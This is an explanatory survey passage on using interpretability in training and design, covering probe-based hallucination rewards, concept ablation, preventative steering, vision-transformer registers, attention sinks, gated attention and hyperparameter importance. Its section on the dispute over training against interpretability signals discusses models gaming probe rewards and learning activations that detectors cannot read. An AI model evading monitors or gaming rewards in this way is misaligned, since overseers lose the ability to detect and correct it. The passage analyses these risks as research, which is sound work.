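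After a warm-up in which only the classifier trains, each iteration updates the masker and then the classifier. The classifier learns from the labels and is penalized for differences between its attribution map and the mask. Training also blends pairs of images from the same class and penalizes the classifier if the explanation does not blend in the same way.

Hong and colleagues tested ALIGN outside its training distribution with VLCS, a benchmark that combines four photograph collections with the same five classes. They trained on one collection and tested on the other three, and the table shows the average over those three. DRE is an earlier method that also trains for consistent explanations but has no masker.

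| Training collection | Ordinary training | DRE | ALIGN |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC2007 | 76.9 | 75.0 | 76.8 |
| LabelMe | 71.2 | 66.5 | 77.2 |
| Caltech101 | 44.2 | 46.2 | 46.6 |
| SUN09 | 65.9 | 69.3 | 63.0 |
| Average | 64.6 | 64.2 | 65.9 |

ALIGN had the highest accuracy in 8 of the 12 pairs of training and test collections, but it did worse than ordinary training in the other 4. When trained on SUN09 and tested on Caltech101, it scored 65.8 percent, against 73.4 percent for ordinary training. The average gain of 1.3 points comes mostly from the networks trained on LabelMe and is modest for a method with a second network and several extra settings.

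The same paper offers good evidence that bad masks do harm. In one variant, the researchers replaced the learned masks with outlines from Segment Anything, a general-purpose program that divides images into objects. Models trained and tested on the same collection were less accurate with these outlines than with no mask guidance, for all four collections. For LabelMe, accuracy fell from 80.3 to 77.7 percent. The paper's text says that such outside masks improved performance, which contradicts its accuracy figures.

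ALIGN also lacks the human knowledge that made the original penalty useful against shortcuts. In the work of Ross and colleagues, a person marks the irrelevant patch in the mask, whereas ALIGN's masker has only the labels and the classifier's probabilities. If the classifier relies on a copyright tag, the masker can select the tag and the penalty will reinforce that reliance, much as IMPACTX could reinforce reliance on a watermark. ALIGN may suppress varied backgrounds, but a developer who has confirmed a particular shortcut should supply the mask.

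### Changing the activations during fine-tuning

A mask over words would rarely help with a language model, because flattery or an invented fact can be worded in almost any way. Researchers therefore work with directions in the model's activations. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, an essay by a researcher who has worked on these methods, describes several ways to do this. Developers can add a probe's score to the loss and let the gradient flow through the probe, use the score only as a reward, or alter the activations during training.

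Concept ablation fine-tuning alters the activations by removing an unwanted concept while the model learns a task. If **v** is the concept's direction, with length 1, each activation **h** becomes

**h**′ = **h** − (**v**ᵀ**h**)**v**

Later layers then receive no signal along **v**, so training cannot teach them to use it. After fine-tuning, the developer stops removing the concept and the model runs normally.

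A model with two features shows why this can have a lasting effect. Suppose the model outputs a weighted sum of a useful feature and an unwanted feature, both features equal 1 in every training example, and the correct output is always 1. If both weights start at zero, gradient descent raises them equally and stops at 0.5 each. If the developer sets the unwanted feature to zero during training, its weight receives no gradient and stays at zero, while the useful weight rises to 1. The two models fit their training examples equally well. On a new input with only the unwanted feature, the first model outputs 0.5 and the second outputs 0.

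Preventative steering adds an unwanted direction, such as one of Chen and colleagues' persona vectors, to the model's activations during fine-tuning. Suppose the training answers are slightly flattering, and reproducing them requires an activation of 3 along the flattery direction, where the model normally has 1. Ordinary fine-tuning would change the weights to raise the activation by 2. If the developer adds 2 at every training step, the weights don't have to change to produce the increase. When the developer removes the addition after training, the activation returns to 1. A real model can fit the data in many other ways, so its activation will rarely return exactly to the original value.

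Both methods depend on the model having an acceptable way to fit the training data. Goodfire describes a simple case in which the data require a concept, and removing one fixed direction for it from the gradient eventually fails because the model learns to represent the concept in another way. The company calls the lesson "not fighting backprop", after backpropagation, the procedure that computes the gradients. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* argues that if the model can do well on the task without the unwanted concept, the intervention only has to be harder to get around than the task is to learn without the concept. Its author, who helped to develop concept ablation fine-tuning, says only that this seemed to work somewhat.

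### Rewards from a frozen model

Rewards for reinforcement learning are easy to compute in mathematics, where a program can check each answer. Checking a biography for invented facts takes a person or a language model with web search, and training needs a great many checks. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) replaced most of the checking with probes, a method they call Reinforcement Learning from Feature Rewards.

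They started from Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open language model from Google, and about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picked out the checkable claims in Gemma's answers and used web search to label each one as supported or hallucinated, meaning invented. It also graded Gemma's attempts to repair the hallucinated claims. The researchers used these labels to train four probes on Gemma's activations:

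- The localization probe finds the stretches of text that contain a checkable claim.
- The classification probe estimates the probability that a claim is hallucinated.
- The retraction probe estimates whether the model has properly withdrawn a false claim.
- The correction probe estimates whether the model has replaced a false claim with a true one.

On held-out examples, the classification probe had an AUC of 0.94 and the others 0.88. The probes were also well calibrated, so about 80 percent of claims with a score of 0.8 were hallucinated. Calibration matters more for a reward than for a simple alarm, because training responds to differences between scores.

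Training then repeats the following steps:

1. The model in training writes an answer, and the first two probes look for hallucinated claims.
2. For each claim that the classification probe flags, the model receives a separate prompt. It chooses whether to maintain, retract or correct the claim and writes the text.
3. A frozen copy of the original Gemma reads that text, and the retraction or correction probe scores the copy's activations.
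4. The original Gemma also judges in words whether the text is legible and on topic. The reward is the product of these two judgments and the probe's score, so text that scores zero on any of them earns nothing.
5. The algorithm updates the model in training but leaves the frozen copy and the probes unchanged.

Retracting a claim is easier than correcting it, so a model could learn to retract everything. To prevent this, the researchers adjusted the reward to keep the ratio of corrections to retractions at about 60 to 40.

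The probe reads the frozen copy's activations, which change only when the text changes, so the model in training cannot raise its reward by rearranging its own activations. No gradient passes through the probe either. This setup reduces the risk of the model exploiting the probe, but the model could still write text that the probe wrongly approves.

After 360 training steps, the trained model and the probes together produced 58 percent fewer hallucinations than the original Gemma. The probes keep running while the model answers. When they flag a claim, the model writes 32 possible repairs, and the reward probes help to select one. The system inserts the repair into the answer, and the model continues from there.

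| System | Fall in hallucinations |
|---|---|
| Trained model alone | 10% |
| Original model with probes, repairs inserted in the answer | about 31% |
| Trained model with probes, repairs kept outside the answer | 31% |
| Trained model with probes, repairs inserted, best of 32 | 58% |

A developer who downloaded only the trained model would get the 10 percent reduction. Of the remaining 48 points, 35 come from inserting repairs into the answer, which makes the model's later claims more accurate, and 13 come from the repairs themselves. Some of the 35 points don't depend on the training. *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's own summary of the work, reports that inserting repairs reduced hallucinations by about 25 percent even with the original model. Training on the reward clearly helped, but it accounts for much less than the full 58 percent reduction.

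The probes caught only 56 percent of the trained model's hallucinations, and about 15 percent of their alarms were false when repairs appeared in the answer. Of the hallucinations they caught, the model corrected 22 percent, properly retracted 36 percent, and mishandled 42 percent. It therefore properly handled about a third of all its hallucinations and corrected about an eighth.

Prasad and colleagues checked several ways the model might have gamed its training. It made 63.4 factual claims per answer, against 63.6 before, so it had not become vaguer. Gemini preferred its answers to the original model's in 50.9 percent of 1,000 comparisons. Scores on most standard benchmarks hardly changed. The largest drop was from 69.2 to 67.2 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, although Goodfire's summary reports no degradation. In rare cases, repeated insertions made the text break down.

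Gemini provided both the labels for the probes and the final count of hallucinations, using the same prompts and tools, which weakens the evaluation. If Gemini labels some kind of false claim as true, the probes will learn to do the same and the evaluation will not reveal the error. The researchers checked labels by hand, but a separate grader would give stronger evidence.

The strongest argument for using probes as rewards is their cost. The researchers estimate that Gemini with web search would have cost $344,064 for the first 300 training steps, while the probes cost about $3,818. The probes also used information that the model could not express when prompted. In a test without training, the original Gemma wrote 256 repairs for each hallucination, and choosing among them with the probes succeeded nearly 15 points more often than choosing by Gemma's written grades.

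### A reward that rose without better results

A feature that describes a model's behavior well can still make a poor reward. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* (2026) tested SAE features from Octo-Base, a model that controls a robot arm, in simulated tasks. The features followed the stages of a task, and in a small pilot they were associated with success. The researchers used them to rank possible sequences of movements and had the robot carry out the highest-ranked one. The selected sequences had a much higher SAE reward than random ones, but the robot completed only one of four tasks, compared with all four under the original model.

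This experiment is very small, and the robot also succeeded only once when the researchers ranked the sequences at random or with random features. The SAE reward may therefore have done no harm, but it didn't help either, even though it rose as intended. The result shows that an interpretability signal can be a poor guide to success even before any training on it. It doesn't show that training damages the signal, because the researchers changed no weights.

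The labels probably explain the difference from the hallucination work. Gemini had graded thousands of repairs, and the reward probes learned to predict those grades. The robot's features were only loosely associated with success. Before using a feature as a reward, a developer can run the same quick test by using the feature to select among the model's existing outputs and measuring whether the selected outputs are better.

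### The dispute over training on interpretability signals

Many safety researchers object to such rewards even when they work. They argue that optimizing against a detector of bad behavior produces some models that behave better and others whose bad behavior the detector now misses. The score improves in both cases, so the developer may lose a working detector when the model looks safe, which is when the detector matters most. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) cites well-known versions of this argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Zvi Mowshowitz. Mowshowitz calls training on interpretability "the most forbidden technique" and would use interpretability only to find out when a model misbehaves.

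One reply is that all training optimizes a proxy for what developers want, and people accept this for a model's outputs. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* sees no basic reason to treat activations differently. Some properties are also easier to specify with activations, such as whether a model behaved well only because it detected a test. A critic of the essay responds that developers who train on outputs can still inspect the reasoning and activations for problems that the outputs hide, but if they train on the activations and the warning signs disappear, they have nothing deeper to inspect.

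Goodfire has two answers. The first is the frozen copy, which the company says has held up over billions of tokens of reinforcement learning. The second comes from the hallucination work, where the reward probes selected repairs about as well when reading the trained model's activations as when reading the original's. If training had mainly taught the model to represent hallucinations differently, the probes should have become worse. But this comparison used a single training run, and Prasad and colleagues accept that further optimization could change the result.

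The company's second answer is to use different tools for training and testing. Training tools run at every step, so they need to use little compute, as SAEs do. Testing happens once before release, so developers can use slower tools, such as AI agents that investigate a model at length, or language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. This would help only if the tools fail in different ways. Goodfire notes that the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how models represent concepts, so several could fail at once on a model that violated it. The company describes all such solutions as hypothetical. In *Don't Fight Backprop*, a 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, the host reports that Goodfire's Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath think developers probably shouldn't use these techniques on the most advanced models yet.

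Byrnes agrees with the critics about ordinary language models. He thinks straightforward training on interpretability is almost certainly a bad idea for them, unless the tools become so good that they can detect any problematic thought. He defends it for a different design, modeled on the human brain. He argues that people have an inborn reward that responds to beliefs, since the mere belief that a distant friend is suffering can be unpleasant. In his account, the brain stores beliefs and desires separately and updates them by different rules. The interpretability signal reads the beliefs and changes the reward, but the reward updates only the desires, so nothing in this loop directly pushes the beliefs to become harder to read.

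He weakened this claim in a correction of February 13, 2026. The separation stops the reward from directly creating bad behavior that the signal misses, but if the system happens to behave that way, the reward can still make it do so more often. Similarly, when the probe reads a frozen copy, training cannot alter the activations it reads for a given text, but can reinforce text that the probe misjudges.

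Language models don't have separate stores for beliefs and desires, so Byrnes's argument doesn't apply to them directly. One reader suggested using the interpretability reward to update only the weights responsible for desires. Nobody knows whether a language model has such weights, or whether developers could create them without making the model less capable.

### Untested cases

The hallucination results cover one model, one behavior and 360 training steps, and they test the easier half of the problem. The probes that detect hallucinations never supplied the reward, so their continued accuracy does not show that they would stay accurate if the model were optimized against them. The retraction and correction probes did supply the reward, but they ran on the frozen copy. Letting the gradient flow through a probe on the model in training would create a much stronger form of the problem, and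 the success of the frozen copy is no reason for confidence that such a probe would stay accurate.

*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* lists several open questions: whether a new probe would work on a model trained against an old one, whether training against one kind of tool damages others, and how much protection it gives to keep the gradient out of the probe. The author is most worried about retraining the probe regularly during training, which would probably make the reward more effective but could also teach the model to form activations that no probe can read. One critic disagrees about the gradient and expects reinforcement learning, which keeps it out of the probe, to be worse, because a model that learns to avoid one probe this way may avoid others too. Neither the author nor the critic offers experimental evidence.

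The two sides also disagree about who has to provide the evidence. The critic who wants a detector kept out of training expects companies to adopt any method that solves a commercial problem unless someone has already shown that it hides bad behavior. The critic thinks companies should instead have to show first that it doesn't. The essay's author replies that a ban based on untested assumptions could rule out useful safety research. The author also doubts that interpretability is reliable enough yet to serve as the final test of a model. If so, losing it would matter less today, but developers would still have to decide what to do once the tools improve.

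An experiment could settle part of this. Researchers would train one model with a probe-based reward and another with expensive outside checks, until a grader not used to train either one found the unwanted behavior equally often in both. They would then compare how well detectors not used in training, including newly trained probes, found the remaining cases in each model. If the detectors missed more cases in the first model, the probe-based reward had made the behavior harder to detect. If they did equally well on both, developers would have evidence that it had not, but only for that behavior and that amount of training. They would still need to repeat the test for a behavior such as deception, where a failed detector would matter far more.

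## Choosing an architecture

A model's architecture is the arrangement of layers and connections that a developer fixes before training. A change to the architecture carries over to every later model with the same design, whereas filters and penalties correct one model at a time. Researchers have linked several well-known design changes to findings about the internals of trained networks. The cases differ in whether the finding came before the design change and in how much of the improvement it explains.

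### Filter size and stride in AlexNet

A convolutional network slides small filters across an image and records how strongly each patch matches each filter. The stride is the number of pixels between one filter position and the next. AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet competition by a wide margin, had first-layer filters of 11 by 11 pixels and a stride of 4.

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, developed a way to see which image patterns activate the inner layers. It works backward from a single activation:

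1. Set every other activation in the layer to zero.
2. Undo the pooling step, in which the network kept only the largest value in each small region. The method records where each of these values was and puts it back there.
3. Set negative values to zero, as the network itself does.
4. Apply the layer's own filters, flipped vertically and horizontally, to reconstruct the layer below.
5. Repeat until the reconstruction reaches the pixels.

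The pictures showed two faults in AlexNet. The first-layer filters responded to very fine or very coarse patterns, with little in between. The second layer showed aliasing, a distortion that occurs when samples are too far apart. For example, stripes that repeat every 5 pixels seem to repeat every 20 when sampled every 4 pixels, but keep their true spacing when sampled every 2.

Zeiler and Fergus therefore reduced the filters to 7 by 7 pixels and the stride to 2. The table shows the percentage of validation images for which the network's first guess was wrong (top-1 error) and the percentage for which its first five guesses were all wrong (top-5 error).

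| Network | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, as rebuilt by Zeiler and Fergus | 40.5 | 18.1 |
| Smaller filters and stride | 38.4 | 16.5 |
| The same, with wider middle layers | 37.5 | 16.0 |

The aliasing disappeared from the pictures, and the top-1 error fell by 2.1 points. However, Zeiler and Fergus did not test the filter size and the stride separately. They also used full connections in layers 3 to 5, where AlexNet had sparse ones because it was split across two graphics processors. A stride of 2 also applies each filter at about four times as many positions, so some of the gain may come from extra computation. Widening the middle layers, which they found by simply trying different sizes, lowered the error by another 0.9 points.

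Another visualization showed that a few first-layer filters had come to dominate the rest, so Zeiler and Fergus began scaling down any filter that grew beyond a fixed size during training. They call this step crucial but don't report the error rate without it.

*What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) describes subjectivity as a major limitation of visualization, because the people who interpret the pictures are usually those who invented the method. Zeiler and Fergus did check some of their pictures by placing a gray square over the matching part of the image, and the activation dropped sharply. But they ran this check on a late layer of the new network, not on the early layers of AlexNet where they had seen the faults.

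### Register tokens in vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and turns each into a token, a list of numbers that every layer updates. Attention in each layer gives each token a weighted mix of information from all the tokens. An extra class token collects information about the whole image. Its attention weights over the patches form an attention map, which researchers often treat as an attribution map.

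*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) started from an unexpected failure of DINOv2, an image model trained without labels. DINOv2 did well on many tasks, but LOST, a program that locates objects using a model's features, gave disappointing results with it after working well with the earlier model DINO. DINOv2's attention maps also had bright spots in empty parts of the background.

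The tokens at these spots had unusually large norms (the norm is the token's length as a vector). About 2.4 percent of tokens had a norm above 150, while most were below 100. These outliers occurred in patches that looked much like their neighbors. A linear probe recovered the position of a normal token 41.7 percent of the time, but the position of an outlier only 22.8 percent of the time. A probe that identified the type of aircraft in a picture from a single token was right 17.1 percent of the time with a normal token and 79.1 percent with an outlier. Darcet and colleagues concluded that large models learn to recognize patches with little content and reuse their tokens to store information about the whole image.

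They then added tokens for this purpose, called registers. The model learns their starting values, processes them in every layer and discards them at the end. The researchers trained three kinds of models, each with no registers and with four. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet, a score for labeling every pixel with the right kind of object (segmentation), and the percentage of images in which LOST correctly located an object.

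| Model | ImageNet, without → with | Segmentation, without → with | Objects located, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III | 84.7 → 84.7 | 38.9 → 39.1 | 11.7 → 27.1 |
| OpenCLIP | 78.2 → 78.1 | 26.6 → 26.7 | 38.8 → 37.1 |
| DINOv2 | 84.3 → 84.8 | 46.6 → 47.9 | 35.3 → 55.4 |

The outliers disappeared from the patches of all three models. LOST worked much better with two of them but slightly worse with OpenCLIP, so removing the outliers does not always help.

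Training a model again is expensive, and differences between two training runs can be mistaken for an effect of the registers. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, avoided both problems by editing finished models. In OpenCLIP, fewer than ten neurons in one layer were consistently very active where outliers formed. The researchers used such neurons to move the outliers out of the image:

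1. Find the neurons with the highest average activation at the outlier positions, over many images.
2. Add one extra token, filled with zeros, to the input.
3. As the model runs, copy each neuron's highest activation to the extra token, and set that neuron's activation to zero for all other tokens.

With DINOv2, moving the large activations out of the image raised the share of images in which LOST correctly located an object from 32.2 to 53.8 percent, close to the 56.2 percent of a version trained with registers. The edit left the weights unchanged, so this is better evidence than the original comparison that outliers inside the image caused LOST's poor results. Deleting the large activations instead of moving them lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy by about 20 percent, so the model needs them somewhere.

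Jiang and colleagues also used the neurons to make a model more robust. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, may misclassify an object if someone writes the name of another object on it. The researchers moved the outliers onto the patches with the writing, which made the model ignore those patches. This reduced the success rate of such attacks from 50.5 to 7.5 percent. Painting over the writing worked just as well (7.6 percent), and both methods need a text-recognition program to find the writing first.

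*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) confirmed the main findings for the largest DINOv2 model but found that some don't hold for other models. Outliers also occurred in small models, and some bright spots in attention maps had no outlier behind them. In PVT, a transformer that processes the image at several resolutions, identifying the object from outliers was less accurate than from normal tokens (63.5 percent against 69.3).

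Their figures also give reason to doubt that removing outliers caused the small gain on ImageNet. DINOv2 models with registers scored 0.4 to 0.7 points higher than those without. But the smallest model, which has no outliers to remove, gained 0.5 points, while the largest gained 0.4. Jiang and colleagues' edit removed the outliers without raising DINOv2's accuracy. The gain probably has another cause, such as differences between training runs.

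Researchers also disagree about what registers do. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that registers supply constants to the attention calculation and don't store information about the image. When they replaced all register values in every layer with averages over 10,000 images, the largest model's accuracy stayed at 87.0 percent, and the accuracy of the three smaller models changed by at most 0.2 percentage points.

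Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, found that registers look constant only because a few huge numbers dominate them. The model shrinks these numbers before it computes attention, so smaller numbers that vary with the image can still affect the result. In the largest DINOv2 model, the last layer's attention output also depended more on the registers than on the patches. Both results could be right if registers carry information about the image that classification doesn't need, perhaps because the class token has already collected it in earlier layers.

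Registers make attention maps cleaner, but in large models the maps leave out the tokens that contribute most to the output. For one image, the patches' contribution was practically unrelated to the layer's total attention output (cosine similarity −0.01). The cleaner maps look more plausible as explanations, but they don't accurately show what drives the output. Lappe and Giese recommend building future models without registers for this reason.

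### Attention sinks in language models

In many language models, a large share of attention goes to the first token of the text, whatever it is. Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues called such tokens attention sinks. The cause lies in softmax, the function that turns scores into attention weights. If s_i is the score of token *i*, its weight is

a_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

and the output is Σ_i a_i**v**_i, where **v**_i is the information that token *i* supplies. The weights always add up to 1, so attention has to go somewhere even if no earlier token is relevant.

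Suppose three irrelevant tokens each have a score of 0. Each gets a weight of 1/3, and the output is a mixture of irrelevant information. If we add a sink with a score of 5 and a value close to zero, its weight is e⁵/(e⁵ + 3) ≈ 0.98, so the output is close to zero. The first token can serve as a sink for the whole text because every later token can attend to it.

Sun and colleagues found that sinks depend on a handful of extremely large activations. In the language model LLaMA2-7B, the largest was about 2,600, while the median was 0.2. Setting four of them to zero lowered the model's average accuracy on five tasks from 68.95 to 36.75 percent. Setting them to their average values left it at 68.94 percent, so the model relies on these activations only as constants. In the example they examined, the sinks added nearly the same vector to every token's output.

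If the model needs a constant, a developer can supply one. Sun and colleagues gave each attention head (one of several attention units that work in parallel) a learned key **k**′ and a learned value **v**′. If **q** is the current token's query and *d* its length, the extra score is s′ = **q**ᵀ**k**′/√d, and the output becomes

(Σ_i exp(s_i)**v**_i + exp(s′)**v**′) / (Σ_i exp(s_i) + exp(s′))

The researchers trained three versions of GPT-2, a small language model: the standard one, one with an extra token at the start of every text, and one with the learned keys and values. Only the third had no massive activations. This result supports their explanation, but the change did not improve performance, which was equal across the three versions. It might make models easier to compress, because huge values are hard to store at low precision, but they did not test this.

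Gated attention, by contrast, improved performance. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiply the attention output Y by numbers between 0 and 1:

Y′ = Y ⊙ σ(XW)

Here X is the layer's input, W contains learned weights, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Since σ(−4) is about 0.018, a gate can almost switch off a head when it has nothing relevant to attend to, so the head no longer needs a sink.

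The team compared more than 30 variants. The table shows some of their results for a model with 15 billion parameters trained on 400 billion tokens. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. MMLU tests general knowledge, and GSM8K tests school mathematics.

| Change | Added parameters (millions) | Perplexity | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6.026 | 58.79 | 52.92 |
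| More attention heads | 201 | 5.953 | 58.45 | 53.30 |
| More expert subnetworks | 400 | 5.964 | 58.84 | 52.54 |
| Gate on the keys | 25 | 6.016 | 59.18 | 50.49 |
| Gate on the values | 25 | 5.820 | 59.17 | 53.97 |
| Gate on the output, one number per head | 1.6 | 5.792 | 60.05 | 54.44 |
| Gate on the output, one number per dimension | 201 | 5.761 | 60.82 | 55.27 |

The gate with only 1.6 million parameters did better than additions more than a hundred times its size, so the gain does not come from a larger model. Gating the output lowered the share of attention on the first token from 46.7 to 4.8 percent and slowed the model by less than 2 percent. It also made training more stable. At a high learning rate, a 48-layer model trained successfully with the gate but failed to train without it. On RULER, a test of long texts, gated models gained more than 10 points on texts longer than those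 in training.

The benefit may shrink with more training. For models with 1.7 billion parameters, the gate lowered perplexity by 0.095 after 400 billion tokens and by 0.050 after 3.5 trillion, although the two runs also used different training settings.

The loss of the sinks may be a side effect of whatever improved the model. Qiu and colleagues attribute the better performance to two other properties of the gate. First, it sits between two linear steps, one that produces the values and one that combines the heads. Without the gate, these are equivalent to a single, more limited linear step, so adding it lets the layer compute functions that it otherwise couldn't. Second, the gate sets much of the output close to zero, depending on the current token. The GPT-2 experiment fits this account, since removing the massive activations did not improve performance, but GPT-2 is too small to show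 whether the same is true of larger models.

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) presents a 2024 explanation of sinks by Gu and colleagues as the motivation for a series of changes to attention, but some of the changes it lists date from 2023, including an earlier form of gating by Bondarenko and colleagues. Researchers had noticed heads that concentrate on uninformative tokens by 2019, so that observation, unlike the detailed explanation, came before all of these designs.

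### Recall in cheaper alternatives to attention

Attention compares every token with all earlier ones. A text of 1,000 tokens requires about 500,000 comparisons, and one of 10,000 tokens about 50 million. State space models instead keep a fixed-size summary and update it with each token, so the computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text. Early versions were worse than attention at predicting text, and research on induction heads suggested a reason.

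Induction heads are attention heads that continue repeated phrases, as does the induction circuit that Wang and Murfet strengthened by reweighting data. *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022) turned this behavior, which Olsson and colleagues had studied in language models, into two small tests. In the first, a marker appears within a sequence of letters and again at the end, and the model has to give the letter that followed it the first time. In the second, called associative recall, the model sees pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" and then "a", and has to answer "2". The table shows the percentage of correct answers from two-layer models. S4D and Gated State Spaces are earlier state space models, and H3 is the design that the paper introduced.

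| Model | Letter after the marker | Associative recall |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 |
| S4D | 35.6 | 86.0 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 |

*Hungry Hungry Hippos* attributes the failures to two missing abilities: remembering the token after a particular event, and comparing tokens across the sequence. H3 provides both. One component passes on recent tokens, another keeps information over long distances, and multiplications between them allow comparisons. On ordinary web text, H3 came within 0.4 perplexity points of a transformer, and a hybrid that kept two attention layers beat the transformer by 1.0 point.

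But the small tests were too easy. Models that passed them could still be poor at recall in real text, where one passage may require many recalls at different distances. *Zoology* (2023) examined gated convolutions, a related family of low-compute designs, and attributed 82 percent of the perplexity gap between them and attention models to recall. To calculate this, it split words into those that complete a phrase from earlier in the text and all others, then measured each group's share of the gap. *Zoology* then introduced a harder test with many recalls per sequence. Hybrids that apply attention only to selected tokens closed 97.4 percent of the gap and still used less compute than full attention on long texts.

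The 82 percent figure shows where the more efficient models make their extra errors, but not which part of the design causes them. The hybrids are only a weak test of the cause, because attention may help with more than recall. Together, the two results are good evidence that recall was the main weakness.

### Searching for an architecture with explanations

In all of these cases, people decided what to change. Architecture search leaves that choice to a program, which tries to find the combination of building blocks with the lowest validation loss. Hosseini and Xie (2020), in *Learning by Self-Explanation, with Application to Neural Architecture Search*, add an explanation to what the program optimizes. Their method uses two networks, an "explainer" whose architecture A can change and an "audience" whose architecture is fixed:

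1. The explainer learns to classify images.
2. For each of the audience's training images, the method finds the small change that most alters the explainer's answer. Pixels that change more count as more important.
3. The audience learns from images reweighted by this importance.
4. The program adjusts A to reduce the sum L_explainer + γL_audience, where both terms are losses on validation images and γ sets the weight of the second.

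Hosseini and Xie report significant improvements on three standard image datasets. But they treat an explanation as good if it helps another network get the right answers, so their method, like IMPACTX, could reward reliance on a watermark. Their objective also doesn't reward designs for being readable by people.

### Whether the findings were needed

The alternative to interpretability is ordinary ablation, in which developers change or remove one part at a time and compare scores. The table gives a judgment for each design.

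| Design change | Did the finding come first? | Would ordinary ablation have found it? | Main measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller filters and stride in AlexNet | Yes | Very likely | Accuracy |
| Registers | Yes | Probably not from ImageNet scores | Locating objects |
| Learned keys and values | Yes | Unlikely | None in performance |
| Gated attention | Not for the version tested here | Yes, and it did | Accuracy and stable training |
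| H3 and hybrids | Yes | Partly | Efficiency |

The AlexNet redesign is the weakest case for interpretability, even though the finding clearly came before the design change. Filter size and stride have few sensible values, so a developer with enough computing power could try them all. The visualizations saved Zeiler and Fergus some of that work, but nobody has measured how much by giving two teams the same number of training runs and letting only one inspect the network's internals.

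Registers are the strongest case. A developer who compared ImageNet scores would have seen a gain of half a point and might reasonably have ignored it. Burtsev and Sapunov had already used extra tokens for translation in 2020, but only examining the outliers gave a reason to try them in vision models. Knowing which neurons produced the outliers also allowed Jiang and colleagues to edit trained models, which they could not have done by ablating whole components.

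The recall tests measure behavior, so a developer can run them without examining the model's internals, but the choice of tests came partly from research on induction heads. The tests also need little compute, because two-layer models are enough to reveal a weakness that developers would otherwise have to train full language models to find.

None of these changes corrected a shortcut, and there is little evidence that they make models more robust. Only the attacks on CLIP involved deliberately making a cue misleading, and in that case the researchers edited a finished model. The gated models did better on texts longer than those they were trained on, but this tests them under changed conditions, not for reliance on shortcuts. A pneumonia network with registers could still rely on the metal letter in the corner of an X-ray.

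## Choosing hyperparameters

Developers also have to choose hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, the number of training steps and the batch size (how many examples the model processes between weight updates). They usually try many combinations and keep the one with the best score on validation data, which the model did not train on. Interpretability can help in three ways. Developers can explain the search to learn which settings affect the score, measure something inside the model to decide how long to train, or use an explanation to choose which layers to change.

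Explaining a hyperparameter search reveals nothing about what the model has learned, although the methods often share names with methods for explaining models. In *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) treat the learning process and the model's output as separate things to explain, and note that most methods cover only the output.

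### Dividing the variance among settings

The usual way to explain a search is functional ANOVA, which Hutter, Hoos and Leyton-Brown (2014), in *An Efficient Approach for Assessing Hyperparameter Importance*, applied to hyperparameters. *Conditional PED-ANOVA* (2026) describes it as a standard tool in automated machine learning. It divides the variance of the score among the settings and their interactions. Suppose a developer tries two learning rates and two batch sizes and gets these validation accuracies:

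| Learning rate | Small batch | Large batch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 70 | 78 | 74 |
| High | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Average | 80 | 84 | 82 |

Each accuracy is the sum of the overall average, an effect of the learning rate, an effect of the batch size and an interaction:

f(θ₁, θ₂) = f₀ + f₁(θ₁) + f₂(θ₂) + f₁₂(θ₁, θ₂)

The learning rate moves accuracy 8 points below or above the average of 82, so its variance is 8² = 64. The batch size moves accuracy by 2 points, so its variance is 4. For the low rate and the small batch, adding these two effects to the average gives 82 − 8 − 2 = 72, but the accuracy is 70, so the interaction is −2. The interaction is 2 or −2 in the other cells too, so its variance is also 4. The total variance is 72, and the learning rate explains 89 percent of it. The batch size and the interaction explain equal shares of the rest because the batch size matters only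 when the learning rate is low.

A real search covers too few combinations to fill in such a table. Hutter and colleagues therefore fit a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to the combinations already tried, and divide the variance of its predictions among the settings and their interactions. They tested this on a program that finds topics in texts, using results from all 288 combinations of three settings. A forest fitted to 100 of them closely reproduced the true averages. Batch size explained 65 percent of the variance in perplexity. Another 18 percent came from the interaction between batch size and the setting that controls how quickly the program forgets old information. That setting mattered much more with small batches.

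A setting can explain much of the variance in performance and still not be worth tuning. If the developer's default in the table is already the high learning rate, tuning the learning rate gains nothing, even though it explains 89 percent of the variance. Hutter and colleagues found a similar case in CPLEX, a commercial program for optimization problems. On one set of problems, individual settings explained 55 percent of the variance in performance, but only 5 percent once the researchers treated every result worse than the default as equal to the default. Most of the original variance came from settings that were best left at their defaults.

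The score also depends on how many values the developer allows for each setting. *HyperSHAP* (Wever, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two settings that each add one point when set correctly. If the first has two possible values and the second has ten, their variances are 0.25 and 0.09, although both are equally useful.

Wever and colleagues instead measure the best score that a developer can reach by tuning a group of settings *S* while leaving the others at their defaults:

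v(*S*) = max score with only *S* tuned

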